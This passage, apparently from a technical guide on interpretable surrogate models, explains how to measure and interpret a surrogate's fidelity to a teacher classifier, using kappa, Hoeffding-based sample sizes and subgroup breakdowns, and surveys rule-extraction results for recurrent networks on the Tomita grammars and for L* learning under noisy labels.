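A surrogate can easily reach high fidelity when the teacher gives almost every input the same label, as with the vasopressor doses of sepsis patients. The procedure below shows how informative a fidelity figure is. It needs only the two models and some inputs, except in the last step, which also needs gold labels.

### Set the test inputs aside first

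The builder needs three separate sets of inputs: one to fit the surrogate, one to choose among versions of it (such as those with different depths or numbers of clusters) and one to test the chosen version. Choosing and testing on the same set inflates the measured fidelity. Suppose 20 versions all have a true fidelity of 90%, and the builder tests each on 200 inputs. Chance typically moves each score by about two points, and if the versions' disagreements with the classifier are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 94%. *J-Miner* avoided this by fixing all variables and rules before running them on the test texts.

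Fidelity on the fitting inputs is still worth recording because it helps explain low fidelity on the test inputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* separates two causes. A student that matches the teacher on the fitting inputs but not on new ones has seen too few examples to determine how the teacher behaves elsewhere, so labelling more inputs may help. If the student doesn't match the teacher even on the fitting inputs, training has not found a good copy. For a small surrogate, this is usually because the complexity budget doesn't allow a closer match.

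The source of the test inputs matters as much as their number. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) compares explanation methods that each generate their own samples, and finds no single measure of fidelity that suits them all. Fidelity also depends on the size of the region tested. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) fitted simple models to a neural network within circles of different sizes around one input, and fidelity generally fell as the circle grew. Fidelity of 95% in a small region may therefore be less impressive than 85% across all inputs.

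### Compare the figure with chance

Suppose a spam filter labels 950 of 1,000 messages "not spam" and 50 "spam". Surrogate A labels every message "not spam". Its fidelity is 95%, the same as the majority baseline, and it gives no information about how the filter recognises spam. Surrogate B labels 50 messages "spam", and the filter also labels 25 of these "spam". B therefore misses 25 spam labels and wrongly adds 25, which makes 50 disagreements in 1,000 messages and a fidelity of 95% again.

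Cohen's kappa separates the two:

$$\kappa = \frac{F - F_{\text{chance}}}{1 - F_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $F$ is the measured fidelity, and $F_{\text{chance}}$ is the fidelity we would expect if the two models assigned labels independently of each other, each at its current label frequencies. For A, $F_{\text{chance}} = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95$, so $\kappa = 0$. For B, $F_{\text{chance}} = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so $\kappa = 0.045/0.095 \approx 0.47$.

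Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if a surrogate copies the teacher's label on some inputs and otherwise picks a label at random, with the teacher's label frequencies, kappa equals the share of labels it copies. Surrogate B therefore agrees with the filter as often as a model that copies 47% of the labels and guesses the rest this way.

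Raw agreement can also mislead when it is low. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic judges of whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. On one group of 2,034 cases, they agreed 56.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.06. These figures imply an $F_{\text{chance}}$ of about 54%, so the judges agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

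Kappa falls sharply when one label dominates, even if the two models rarely disagree. Because of this known drawback, *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares the labels two models gave to research papers, also reports Gwet's AC1, which stays stable in such cases. With two labels, AC1 takes chance agreement to be $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of inputs that the two models label "spam". This gives 0.947 for surrogate A and 0.945 for surrogate B, so A scores slightly higher even though it is useless. Someone judging a surrogate needs the warning that a low kappa gives, although AC1's stability may be welcome when comparing two human raters.

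Neither the majority baseline nor kappa shows whether the surrogate has copied this specific teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* describes three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, although none has copied another. The suggested control is to train a second teacher independently, distil a surrogate from it in the same way, and measure how often that surrogate agrees with the first teacher. This shows how much of the agreement is specific to the teacher, as does the comparison with a model fitted to the gold labels, which takes less compute.

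100% fidelity is rarely a realistic target. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that even students with the same design as their teachers never reached it.

A teacher that samples its answers, as many language models do, can give different answers to the same input. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) ran such a teacher 20 times in each of 1,998 test situations and divided the surrogate's score by the teacher's agreement with its own earlier answers. This ratio can exceed 100%. If the teacher answers "toxic" 80% of the time for a given text, two of its answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, but a surrogate that always answers "toxic" matches it 80% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 118%. A builder who can switch off sampling should do so before collecting labels.

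### Break the figure down

The first breakdown is by the teacher's label. Surrogate A agrees with the filter on 100% of the messages that the filter labels "not spam" and on none of those it labels "spam". Surrogate B agrees on 97.4% and 50%, respectively. These two rates, which Poyiadzi and colleagues report, clearly show the difference between A and B without any correction for chance.

A reader can also use the two rates to recalculate fidelity for a different mix of inputs. *J-Miner*'s two-class test sets contain equal numbers of each gold class, but few inboxes are half spam. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the filter on 90% of the messages the filter labels "spam" and on 98% of the rest. If the two groups are the same size, fidelity is 94%. If the filter labels only 5% of messages "spam", fidelity rises to 97.6%, but the surrogate's "spam" labels become less reliable. Out of 1,000 messages,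 the surrogate labels 64 "spam", and the filter disagrees on 19 of those.

When the inputs concern people, the builder should also compare fidelity across groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) proves that whether a surrogate preserves a teacher's unequal treatment of groups depends more on differences in fidelity between the groups than on overall fidelity. Suppose a lender's network approves 60% of 900 applicants from group A and 40% of 100 applicants from group B. The surrogate matches every decision for group A but approves 20 people in group B the network refused. Its fidelity is 98%, yet it approves 60% of both groups, so an auditor who examined only the surrogate would find no gap in approval rates.

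*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) summarizes such differences in two ways. The first is the largest gap between any group's fidelity and the overall fidelity, which is 18 points in the lending example. The second is the average difference in fidelity between groups, which is 20 points in the same example.

For sequences, the builder should report fidelity by length, as Weiss and colleagues did by testing automata on 1,000 random strings of each of several lengths, up to 1,000 symbols. The builder should also report the majority baseline by length, because it can change too. Suppose a network correctly accepts only strings with balanced brackets, and each test string is a random sequence of symbols drawn from 26 letters, an opening bracket and a closing bracket. An automaton that rejects everything matches the network on about 49% of strings of length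 10, 90% at length 50 and 96% at length 100, because balanced strings become rarer as length increases.

The surrogate and the network may also generalise differently to long sequences. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) found that extracted automata sometimes did better than their networks on sequences longer than those in training. With two classes, the more the surrogate's accuracy exceeds the network's, the lower the highest possible fidelity.

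The last breakdown is by the teacher's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen label. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) found, on two image datasets, that confidence strongly predicts whether separately trained models agree. Overall fidelity therefore depends on the share of test inputs that are hard for the teacher. If a surrogate agrees with the teacher on 95% of confident decisions and 65% of the others, its fidelity is 92% when nine tenths of decisions are confident and 83% when six tenths are. Leaving out uncertain cases, as the test of the hospital-mortality surrogate did, makes fidelity look higher.

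Disagreements between the surrogate and the teacher are most worth examining when the teacher's confidence is high. If the teacher's probability is 0.99, the surrogate has probably missed something that the teacher relies on, whereas at 0.52 a tiny difference between the models can reverse the label.

### Compare probabilities as well as labels

Two models can give the same label with very different confidence. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that this is a serious problem when people use the confidence to make decisions. A hospital might send every case with confidence below 0.8 to a specialist. If the network and the surrogate give a case the same label, but with confidence of 0.99 and 0.55, the surrogate has perfect label fidelity on that case, yet only the surrogate would send it to the specialist.

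*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* therefore pairs label agreement with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $p_k$ as the teacher's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ as the surrogate's, the divergence for one input is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(teacher ‖ surrogate), is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.02 nats for a surrogate that gives 0.95 and 0.05, and 0.54 nats for one that gives 0.55 and 0.45.

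Decision trees cause a difficulty here. If all the fitting inputs at a leaf had the same hard label, the leaf gives the other class a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite even when the teacher's probability for that class is only 0.01. One such leaf makes the whole average infinite. *ExplainReduce* instead uses the squared Hellinger distance, usually defined as

$$H^2(p, q) = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k q_k}$$

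This always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.005 for the tree leaf and 0.195 for the surrogate that gave 0.55. An automaton that only accepts or rejects has no probabilities to compare, so fidelity by teacher confidence has to be used instead.

### How many test inputs are enough

Suppose the builder will accept a surrogate if it agrees with the teacher on at least a share $p$ of $n$ fresh inputs. A poor surrogate can still pass by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the probability of this. Let $q$ be the true rate of disagreement and $\hat{q}$ the rate in the test. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$,

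$$\Pr[\hat{q} \leq q - \varepsilon] \leq \exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

A surrogate passes if $\hat{q} \leq 1 - p$. If its true fidelity is below $p - \varepsilon$, then $q$ is above $1 - p + \varepsilon$, so it can pass only if the test underestimates $q$ by more than $\varepsilon$. To keep the probability of that at or below $\delta$, the builder sets $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2) = \delta$ and solves for $n$:

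$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\delta = \varepsilon = 0.05$, this is $2.996/0.005 \approx 599.1$, so the builder needs 600 inputs. Hong and colleagues used these settings to validate register automata. With $p = 0.95$, they allowed at most $600 \times 0.05 = 30$ disagreements, and a surrogate that passes has a fidelity of at least $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$ with 95% confidence.

| Tolerance | Inputs for 95% confidence | Inputs for 99% confidence |
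|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 231 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 922 |
| 0.02 | 3,745 | 5,757 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 23,026 |

Raising the confidence level requires few extra inputs, but halving the tolerance requires four times as many. Each subgroup also needs its own sample, so to give the same guarantee for each of four ranges of sequence length, the builder needs 600 inputs in each range.

The formula is cautious because it has to hold for every possible rate of disagreement. A surrogate with a true fidelity of exactly 90% would average 60 disagreements in 600, and the chance of 30 or fewer is below 1 in 100,000. An exact binomial calculation shows that 30 disagreements support a fidelity of about 93%, not just 90%.

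The classical bound for trees of depth 3 with 20 yes/no features required about 5,900 inputs at the same settings. It adds a term for the number of candidate trees to the same formula, because the guarantee must hold for whichever tree the fitting procedure picks. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* also derives its guarantee from the training sample, so the sample size it requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates too. Testing a finished surrogate on fresh inputs avoids this growth.

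Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to kappa. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing $n$ inputs from the test set with replacement, recalculating the measure, repeating this many times and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Even with 400 trials, this range spanned about 0.2 in their simulations of a version of kappa with a true value of 0.5.

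### What repeated attempts cost

The 95% confidence applies to one test of one surrogate. If the builder revises a surrogate that fails and tests it again, a poor surrogate gets another chance to pass. With $B$ attempts, the probability that a poor surrogate passes at least once can be as high as $B\delta$. Running each test at $\delta/B$ keeps the total to at most $\delta$, but adds $\ln B/(2\varepsilon^2)$ inputs to each test. For ten attempts, that is about 460 more, or 1,060 per test.

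Hong and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of 600 inputs, so by this calculation the formal confidence for a whole run could be as low as 50%. The actual risk was much smaller because the formula is very conservative. They also drew a fresh sample for every round. This is essential because a builder who corrects the surrogate on the 30 inputs where it disagreed, then retests it on the same 600, is testing it on inputs used to fit it.

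### What the guarantee covers

The calculation assumes that the builder draws the test inputs independently from one source, the reference distribution, and the guarantee holds only for that source. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the classifier on every recording from one model of heart monitor, which supplies 2% of the test recordings. This lowers fidelity by only two percentage points. If a hospital buys that monitor for half its wards, fidelity there falls to about 50% or lower, even though the classifier and the surrogate have not changed.

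Independence is easy to overlook with sequences. Hourly records from the same patient resemble each other, so 600 records from ten patients are not 600 independent inputs. The builder should sample patients rather than records, and take one record from each patient.

### Split fidelity by whether the teacher is right

Overall fidelity is a poor measure of how well a surrogate reproduces the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher is 95% accurate, a surrogate that matches all of its correct decisions and none of its errors still has a fidelity of 95%.

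With two classes, the builder can calculate the two parts from three figures that papers often publish: the teacher's accuracy $a$, the fidelity $F$ and the surrogate's accuracy $s$. Let $x$ be the share of all inputs on which the teacher is right and the surrogate agrees. The other shares follow:

| | Surrogate agrees | Surrogate disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | $x$ | $a - x$ |
| Teacher wrong | $F - x$ | $1 - a - F + x$ |

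The surrogate is right in the top left cell, where it agrees with a correct teacher, and in the bottom right, where it disagrees with a wrong one. Adding these cells gives $s = 2x + 1 - a - F$, and therefore

$$x = \frac{s + a + F - 1}{2}$$

For *J-Miner*'s sarcasm scorecard, $a = 0.888$, $F = 0.750$ and $s = 0.738$, so $x = 0.688$. The scorecard agrees with the teacher on $0.688/0.888 \approx 77\%$ of the inputs where the teacher is right, and on $(0.750 - 0.688)/(1 - 0.888) \approx 55\%$ of those where it is wrong. For toxicity, $a = 0.855$, $F = 0.905$ and $s = 0.843$, so the scorecard agrees with the teacher on about 94% of the inputs where the teacher is right and 71% of those where it is wrong. *J-Miner*'s direct counts of reproduced errors confirm both results.

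| Task | Fidelity | Agreement where the teacher is right | Agreement where it is wrong | Teacher errors in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 98.3% | 99% | 50% | 6 |
| Formality | 95.3% | 96% | 77% | 31 |
| Toxicity | 90.5% | 94% | 71% | 87 |
| IMDB film reviews | 89.5% | 91% | 64% | 33 |
| Tweet sentiment | 84.3% | 86% | 68% | 57 |
| Sarcasm | 75.0% | 77% | 55% | 67 |

The scorecards match their teachers less often on the teachers' errors in every task. The sarcasm scorecard reproduces 55% of its teacher's errors, so an auditor who finds one has little better than an even chance that the scorecard makes the same mistake. This is still more than coincidence, since a scorecard with the same accuracy whose errors were unrelated to the teacher's would reproduce only 26%.

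*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency for this comparison. It applies kappa to whether each model is right or wrong, instead of to the labels. With two classes, the observed agreement is still $F$, but chance agreement becomes $as + (1-a)(1-s)$. This is 0.685 for sarcasm and 0.744 for toxicity, so error consistency is about 0.21 and 0.63. Most of the sarcasm scorecard's 75% fidelity is therefore agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach by chance.

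Klein and colleagues warn that a difference in accuracy caps error consistency. The sarcasm scorecard is 15 points less accurate than its teacher, so its fidelity cannot exceed 85%, nor its error consistency about 0.52. Readers therefore need both accuracies to interpret error consistency.

These percentages are also imprecise because they are based on few errors. The 55% comes from 67 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 43% to 67%. The 50% for spam comes from six errors and is almost uninformative. To collect 100 errors from a teacher that is 98% accurate, the builder needs about 5,000 inputs with gold labels. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the gold labels. With more than two classes, the formula fails because the two models can choose different wrong classes, so the builder has to count the cases directly.

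### What a fidelity report must state

- Where the test inputs came from, how many there were, and whether the builder used any of them to fit or choose the surrogate
- The surrogate's size and coverage
- Fidelity with a confidence interval, next to the majority baseline, kappa and the agreement of a model fitted to the gold labels
- Fidelity by class, sequence length and teacher confidence, and by group where the inputs concern people, with the number of inputs in each
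- The average distance between the two models' probabilities, if the surrogate gives any
- How many surrogates the builder tested before accepting this one
- The accuracy of both models, and their agreement where the teacher is right and where it is wrong

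## Where surrogates break down: hard tasks and noisy data

A fidelity report shows how often a surrogate disagrees with its teacher and on which inputs, but not why. Low fidelity has four common causes, and each needs a different fix. The surrogate may be too small, or its features may leave out something the teacher uses. The fitting procedure may fail to find a good surrogate even when one exists. Or the teacher's decisions may be so erratic that no small model could reproduce them.

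### Telling the causes apart

The builder can test whether the surrogate is too small by raising its complexity budget. If size is the problem, fidelity rises on new inputs as well as on those used to fit the surrogate. This happened with *J-Miner*'s sarcasm scorecard each time the number of variables doubled.

If a surrogate lacks features it needs to match the teacher, making it larger can't raise its fidelity past a certain limit. A surrogate gives the same label to any two inputs with identical features, so if the teacher labels them differently, the surrogate must disagree with it on at least one of them. Suppose 100 reviews contain none of a scorecard's words and the teacher labels 60 of them positive. Any scorecard using only those words must give all 100 the same label, so it can match the teacher on at most 60. When too few inputs have identical features to calculate the limit this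 way, the builder can fit a large, flexible model, such as a random forest, to the same features. If the forest's fidelity also stalls, the features are probably limiting the surrogate.

A planted test detects failures in the fitting procedure. The builder generates a random surrogate within the budget, labels some inputs with it and runs the procedure on those labels. The random surrogate matches those labels perfectly, so any shortfall on those inputs comes from the procedure. The search that reached only 79% on the two-parity language would have failed this test, since a perfect register automaton of the same size existed.

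When the teacher is erratic, a larger tree can always match more of its labels on the fitting inputs, so it is easy to conclude that the surrogate was too small. But on fresh inputs the larger tree's fidelity hardly improves, and may fall. A more direct check for an erratic teacher is to change inputs in ways that shouldn't matter and count how often the teacher's label changes.

### Languages in which every symbol counts

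Some tasks make extraction difficult even when the teacher has learned them perfectly. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used the seven Tomita grammars to look for a property of the task that predicts this difficulty, and proposed a measure called average edit distance.

The measure starts from all strings of a given length $N$. For each accepted string, it counts the fewest symbols that someone would have to change to get a rejected string, and for each rejected string the fewest changes that would get an accepted one. With $P$ as the set of accepted strings, $R$ as the set of rejected ones and $d$ as the number of positions at which two strings differ, the average edit distance is

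$$D^N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\min_{y \in R} d(x,y) + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{y \in R}\min_{x \in P} d(x,y)\right)$$

Grammar 1 accepts only strings made entirely of 1s. At length 8 it accepts one string, which is a single change away from rejection. Each of the other 255 strings needs one change per 0 to be accepted, an average of 4.02 changes. The mean of the averages for accepted and rejected strings, 1 and 4.02, is 2.51.

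| Grammar | Accepted strings | Length 8 | Length 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| 2 | "10" repeated | 2.51 | 4.00 |
| 3 | An odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 4 | No three 0s in a row | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| 5 (parity) | Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 (modulo 3) | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is divisible by 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
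| 7 | A block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | 1.17 | 1.75 |

The distance grows with length for the easy grammars because most long strings are far from any accepted one. It never grows for the parity grammar, which rejects every string of odd length. In a string of even length, the two counts are both even or both odd, and changing any symbol switches between these cases and so changes the label. In the modulo-3 grammar, any change to an accepted string makes it rejected, and about half of the possible changes to a rejected string make it accepted.

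This makes extraction fragile because every symbol matters and later symbols don't correct an earlier error. Under "no three 0s in a row", an automaton in the wrong state returns to the correct one at the next 1, unless it has already rejected the string. An automaton that tracks parity (whether the number of 1s is even) stays in the wrong state until it makes a second error. If it made a wrong transition at a random 1% of steps, it would finish in the correct state on only $(1 + 0.98^{100})/2 \approx 57\%$ of strings of 100 symbols, barely better than guessing.

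### Results by type of network

Wang and colleagues trained five types of recurrent network on each grammar until they made no errors on the training strings. The two hard grammars needed much larger networks, with about 30,100 weights for parity and 10,500 for modulo 3, compared with 1,220 for each of the others. The team then clustered the hidden states with K-means and built an automaton from the clusters. They repeated this for ten random starting values of the hidden state and every number of clusters from 3 to 15, producing 130 automata per network type and grammar. They counted an extraction as successful if the automaton made no errors on held-out strings.

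The types differ in how they combine the new symbol with the hidden state. An Elman network, the simplest, adds a weighted copy of each. A second-order network multiplies them:

$$h_i^{t+1} = g\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, h_j^t\, x_k^t\Big)$$

Here $h^t$ is the hidden state, $x^t$ encodes the symbol as a single 1 among 0s, and $g$ squashes each result into a fixed range. The symbol in effect selects the weight matrix that transforms the hidden state. An automaton works similarly, with a separate table of next states for each symbol. A multiplicative-integration network (MI-RNN) approximates this symbol-specific transformation with fewer weights, and LSTMs and GRUs use gates that control what the hidden state keeps.

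| Network | Easier grammars | Parity and modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | Correct automata, often with fewer clusters than other types needed | Correct automata for both |
| MI-RNN | Correct automata | Correct for modulo 3, with conflicting reports for parity |
| LSTM, GRU | Correct automata | No correct automata |
| Elman | Correct automata, but usually the lowest success rates | No correct automata |

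Wang and colleagues state in one passage that only second-order networks yielded a perfect automaton on the parity grammar, but in another that MI-RNN did too. Success rates were also lower than a reader might expect from the average accuracies. On "10 repeated", automata from Elman networks were close to 100% accurate, but only about one in ten was exactly right. For most network types, the success rate rarely exceeded 50% on the easier grammars other than the first.

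In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, even second-order networks yielded a correct automaton in only 75% of extractions on average. The rate was 100% on grammar 1 and lowest, at 50%, on grammar 3, although grammar 3 is not one of the hardest by average edit distance. Part of the reason is that the correct automaton for grammar 3 has five states, so the 20 extractions with only three or four clusters could not succeed. The networks had also trained only on strings of at least three symbols, and the automata that matched the networks had a sixth state to handle this minimum length.

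Wang and colleagues were surprised that LSTMs and GRUs failed on the hard grammars. They suggest that the gates can distinguish states even when the hidden vectors for those states lie close together, so K-means merges them. If that is right, a good automaton exists and the fitting procedure misses it. The L* experiments of Weiss and colleagues support this explanation, since they recovered the correct automaton from a GRU on all seven grammars.

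Average edit distance doesn't measure difficulty for every learner, and L* is one exception. The correct modulo-3 automaton has only three states. The strings 0 and 1 are both rejected, but adding a 0 to each gives 00, which is also rejected, and 10, which is accepted. That single ending separates the two rejecting states. A learner that chooses its own queries, as L* does, benefits when changing one symbol changes the label, because almost any comparison is informative. Average edit distance is therefore more useful for predicting trouble with clustering, or with features that ignore some of the symbols, than for ranking tasks in general.

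Perhaps surprisingly, correct automata were also easier to extract from larger teachers. On grammar 3, second-order networks with more than 20 hidden units gave the correct automaton for most numbers of clusters, while smaller networks did so for far fewer. Two networks with only nine units made no errors on short test strings, but the automata extracted from them for grammars 3 and 4 classified only 93% and 98% of those strings correctly. Because the networks made no errors, these figures also measure fidelity. A larger network seems to have more room to keep its states apart.

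### How long the network has trained

*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* also tracked rule extraction across training epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The published table labels the figures as errors, but they make sense only as accuracies.

| Grammar | Epoch | Network, short strings | Network, 200 symbols | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
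| 3 | 10 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 30 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 40 | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 750 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| 5 | 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On grammar 3, the automaton was correct by epoch 10, before the network had finished learning. On the parity grammar, it became correct only at epoch 800, when the network suddenly stopped making errors. Training had stalled until then, and the hidden states had probably not yet separated into the right groups.

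The paper concludes that extracting the correct automaton takes less effort than training a perfect network. This helps someone who wants to find the rule, but is much less helpful to someone who wants to describe the network. At epoch 40, the correct automaton for grammar 4 had a fidelity of about 1% on strings of 200 symbols, the same as the network's accuracy. Nearly all strings of that length contain three 0s in a row, and the network wrongly accepted them.

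### Four wrong training labels

The grammar experiments so far used correct labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, also flipped the labels of two accepted and two rejected strings in the training set. They then extracted one automaton from each network using 20 clusters and measured its fidelity.

| Network | Grammar 3 | Grammar 4 | Grammar 7 |
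|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GRU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Elman | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| MI-RNN | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

Every network was at least 99% accurate on both the clean and the noisy data, so the wrong labels did little harm to the networks. Most automata also matched their networks well. The exception was MI-RNN, which Wang and colleagues describe as more sensitive to noise.

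Their evidence points at least as much to the clustering. The MI-RNN networks were still 99% accurate, and fidelity rose when the team increased the number of clusters from 6 towards 30. Without fidelity figures for networks trained on clean labels with the same settings, we can't tell how much of the shortfall the four labels caused. With two classes, a majority baseline has a fidelity of at least 0.50, so the automaton with a fidelity of 0.40 was no use as a description of the network. These results come from a single trial, and a few more might have settled the matter.

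A separate test in the same study checked how erratic the networks were. The team took 200-symbol strings that a network had classified correctly and tried one-symbol changes that left the correct label unchanged. MI-RNN kept its label every time on all three grammars, so an erratic teacher is unlikely to explain the poor surrogate fidelity. But for about 96% of accepted strings, at least one harmless change made the Elman network for grammar 3 reject the string. An automaton had matched an Elman network perfectly on short strings from this grammar, so a test on short strings can miss a teacher that becomes erratic on long ones.

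### L* with noisy answers

L* is more vulnerable to noise than clustering because it assumes every answer is correct. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) tested an optimised version of L* on several hundred random automata, most with 20 to 60 states. They corrupted each automaton's answers and checked whether the learned automaton was closer to the original automaton or to the corrupted answers. They replaced each equivalence query with a test on random strings averaging 99 symbols, and stopped the learner after at most 250 rounds.

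In the simplest kind of noise, each string's label flips with a small probability and stays flipped. Querying a mislabeled string again therefore returns the same wrong label, as it would with a network that misclassifies the string. The state counts in the table come from a separate set of runs.

| Labels flipped | Disagreement with the rule | Disagreement with the noisy answers | States learned |
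|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 13.3% | 183 |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 142 |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.57% | 95 |
| 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 77 |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.10% | 67 |

When one label in a thousand was wrong, the learner's automaton disagreed with the noisy labels on 0.10% of strings. This was almost exactly the share that had been flipped, so the learner had recovered the rule and removed nearly all of the noise. When one label in a hundred was wrong, it recovered neither the rule nor the noisy labels, and the error grew more than twelvefold. The turning point was a noise rate of around 0.25%.

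Much of this is due to how the learner tests its proposed automata. With Ye and colleagues' settings, the first test uses about 1,200 random strings, and later tests use more. At 1% noise, about 12 of the first 1,200 have flipped labels. The learner treats a flipped label that contradicts the proposed automaton as a genuine counterexample, and it adds a state for each counterexample. It then uses more noisy answers to work out the new state's transitions, so one wrong label can produce wrong transitions that affect many other strings.

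A builder can remove some of the surplus states afterwards. Ye and colleagues saved the automaton every ten rounds and returned the smallest one that almost matched the final one. At 0.1% noise, this cut the average size from 67 states to 45 with no clear loss of accuracy. At 1% noise, it removed almost no states.

Random changes to the input had a similar effect. Here the noisy device replaced each symbol with a small probability before classifying the string. When this changed fewer than 0.1% of labels, the learned automaton made about 40 times fewer errors than the device. When it changed more than roughly 0.2%, the automaton made more errors than the device.

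The results were different when the noise was structured. Ye and colleagues combined the original automaton with a counter that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each symbol. The combined device also accepted any string whose total ended at zero or below. However rare these extra acceptances were, the learned automaton was further from the original rule than the device was, and on average it was closer to the device than to the rule. In another test, strings that began with a forbidden sequence were accepted at random half the time. The learner slightly favoured the automaton that rejects all such strings.

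So L* tends to recover the underlying rule when the teacher's errors are rare and random, and to reproduce the errors when they follow a pattern. This suits an auditor fairly well, since systematic errors usually matter more than scattered ones. But Ye and colleagues added noise to automata, not networks, and left the question of which kind of noise a recurrent network's errors resemble to future work. The LSTM that accepted email addresses without an @ suggests that networks can also make systematic errors.

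### Exceptions that no small model can hold

Wrong labels in the training data can make the teacher erratic, because a network with enough weights can memorise the mislabelled examples along with the rule. The surrogate is usually too small to memorise those examples.

Suppose 10,000 training texts include 100 with randomly flipped labels. Recording which 100 they are takes about 800 bits. A decision tree of depth 3 over 20 yes/no features can store at most about 38 bits, because there are only $20^7 \times 2^8$ possible trees. Such a tree can't store the whole list, though it may match a few of the flipped labels by luck.

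Ye and colleagues prove a stronger statement about languages with randomly flipped labels. If each label flips with probability $p$, the probability that a fixed language matches the noisy one on the first $n$ strings is at most $\max(p, 1-p)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. There are only countably many computer programs, so the probability that any of them, including a finite automaton of any size, describes the noisy language exactly is also zero.

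Memorised exceptions lower fidelity only slightly if they stay isolated. If the surrogate has the true rule and the network has memorised all 100 wrong labels, fidelity on the training texts is 99%, and the exceptions may never come up again. They do more damage when the network also mislabels new reviews because they resemble mislabelled ones. The builder can avoid fitting the surrogate to the isolated exceptions by having the network label new texts instead of reusing its training data.

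### Students that could match the teacher but don't

Even clean data and sufficient capacity don't guarantee a faithful student. The clearest evidence comes from *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, where many students had the same architecture as their teachers and so could have matched them perfectly with the same weights.

Copying worked on an easy task, recognizing handwritten digits. A small network trained on only 200 examples labelled extra images for a student with the same architecture, and with enough of these images the two agreed on more than 99% of the test set. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a larger network and a student with the same architecture agreed on less than 80% of test images, even after the student had trained on many additional synthetic ones. With text, an LSTM that classified film reviews and a student with the same architecture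 had similar accuracy (79.4% and 80.4%) but agreed on only 86.5% of reviews.

More data raised the students' agreement with their teacher on the test images only a little and lowered it on their training data, so too few inputs were not the main problem. With 50,000 synthetic images added, a student with the same capacity as its teacher matched it on only 95% of the student's training inputs. Under the heaviest distortions of the training images, agreement on the training inputs was about 60%.

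The students were therefore failing to fit the labels in front of them. Longer training helped only slightly. In a simplified experiment, agreement on the training data was 79% after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. The team then started the student part of the way towards a known solution by mixing the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ with random ones $\theta_r$:

$$\theta_s = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

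With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or less, the trained student still copied the teacher poorly, but at 0.375 their agreement jumped to nearly 100%. When the student started too far from the teacher's final weights, gradient descent led it to a different basin of the loss from the teacher's. Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* weights made no difference.

Trees and automata aren't usually trained by gradient descent, but greedy tree-growing and simulated annealing can also get stuck, for different reasons. If a surrogate has low fidelity on the inputs used to fit it, a builder should try several starting points, another learning algorithm or, for a small tree, an exact solver before concluding that the complexity budget is too small.

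Using the average of five LSTMs as the film-review teacher, instead of a single LSTM, also raised a single student's agreement with the teacher from 86.5% to 90.8%. Averaging may remove some of the individual networks' quirks. It is useful to someone who can choose which teacher to deploy, but not to an auditor of one particular network, because the surrogate would describe the average.

### Narrowing the coverage

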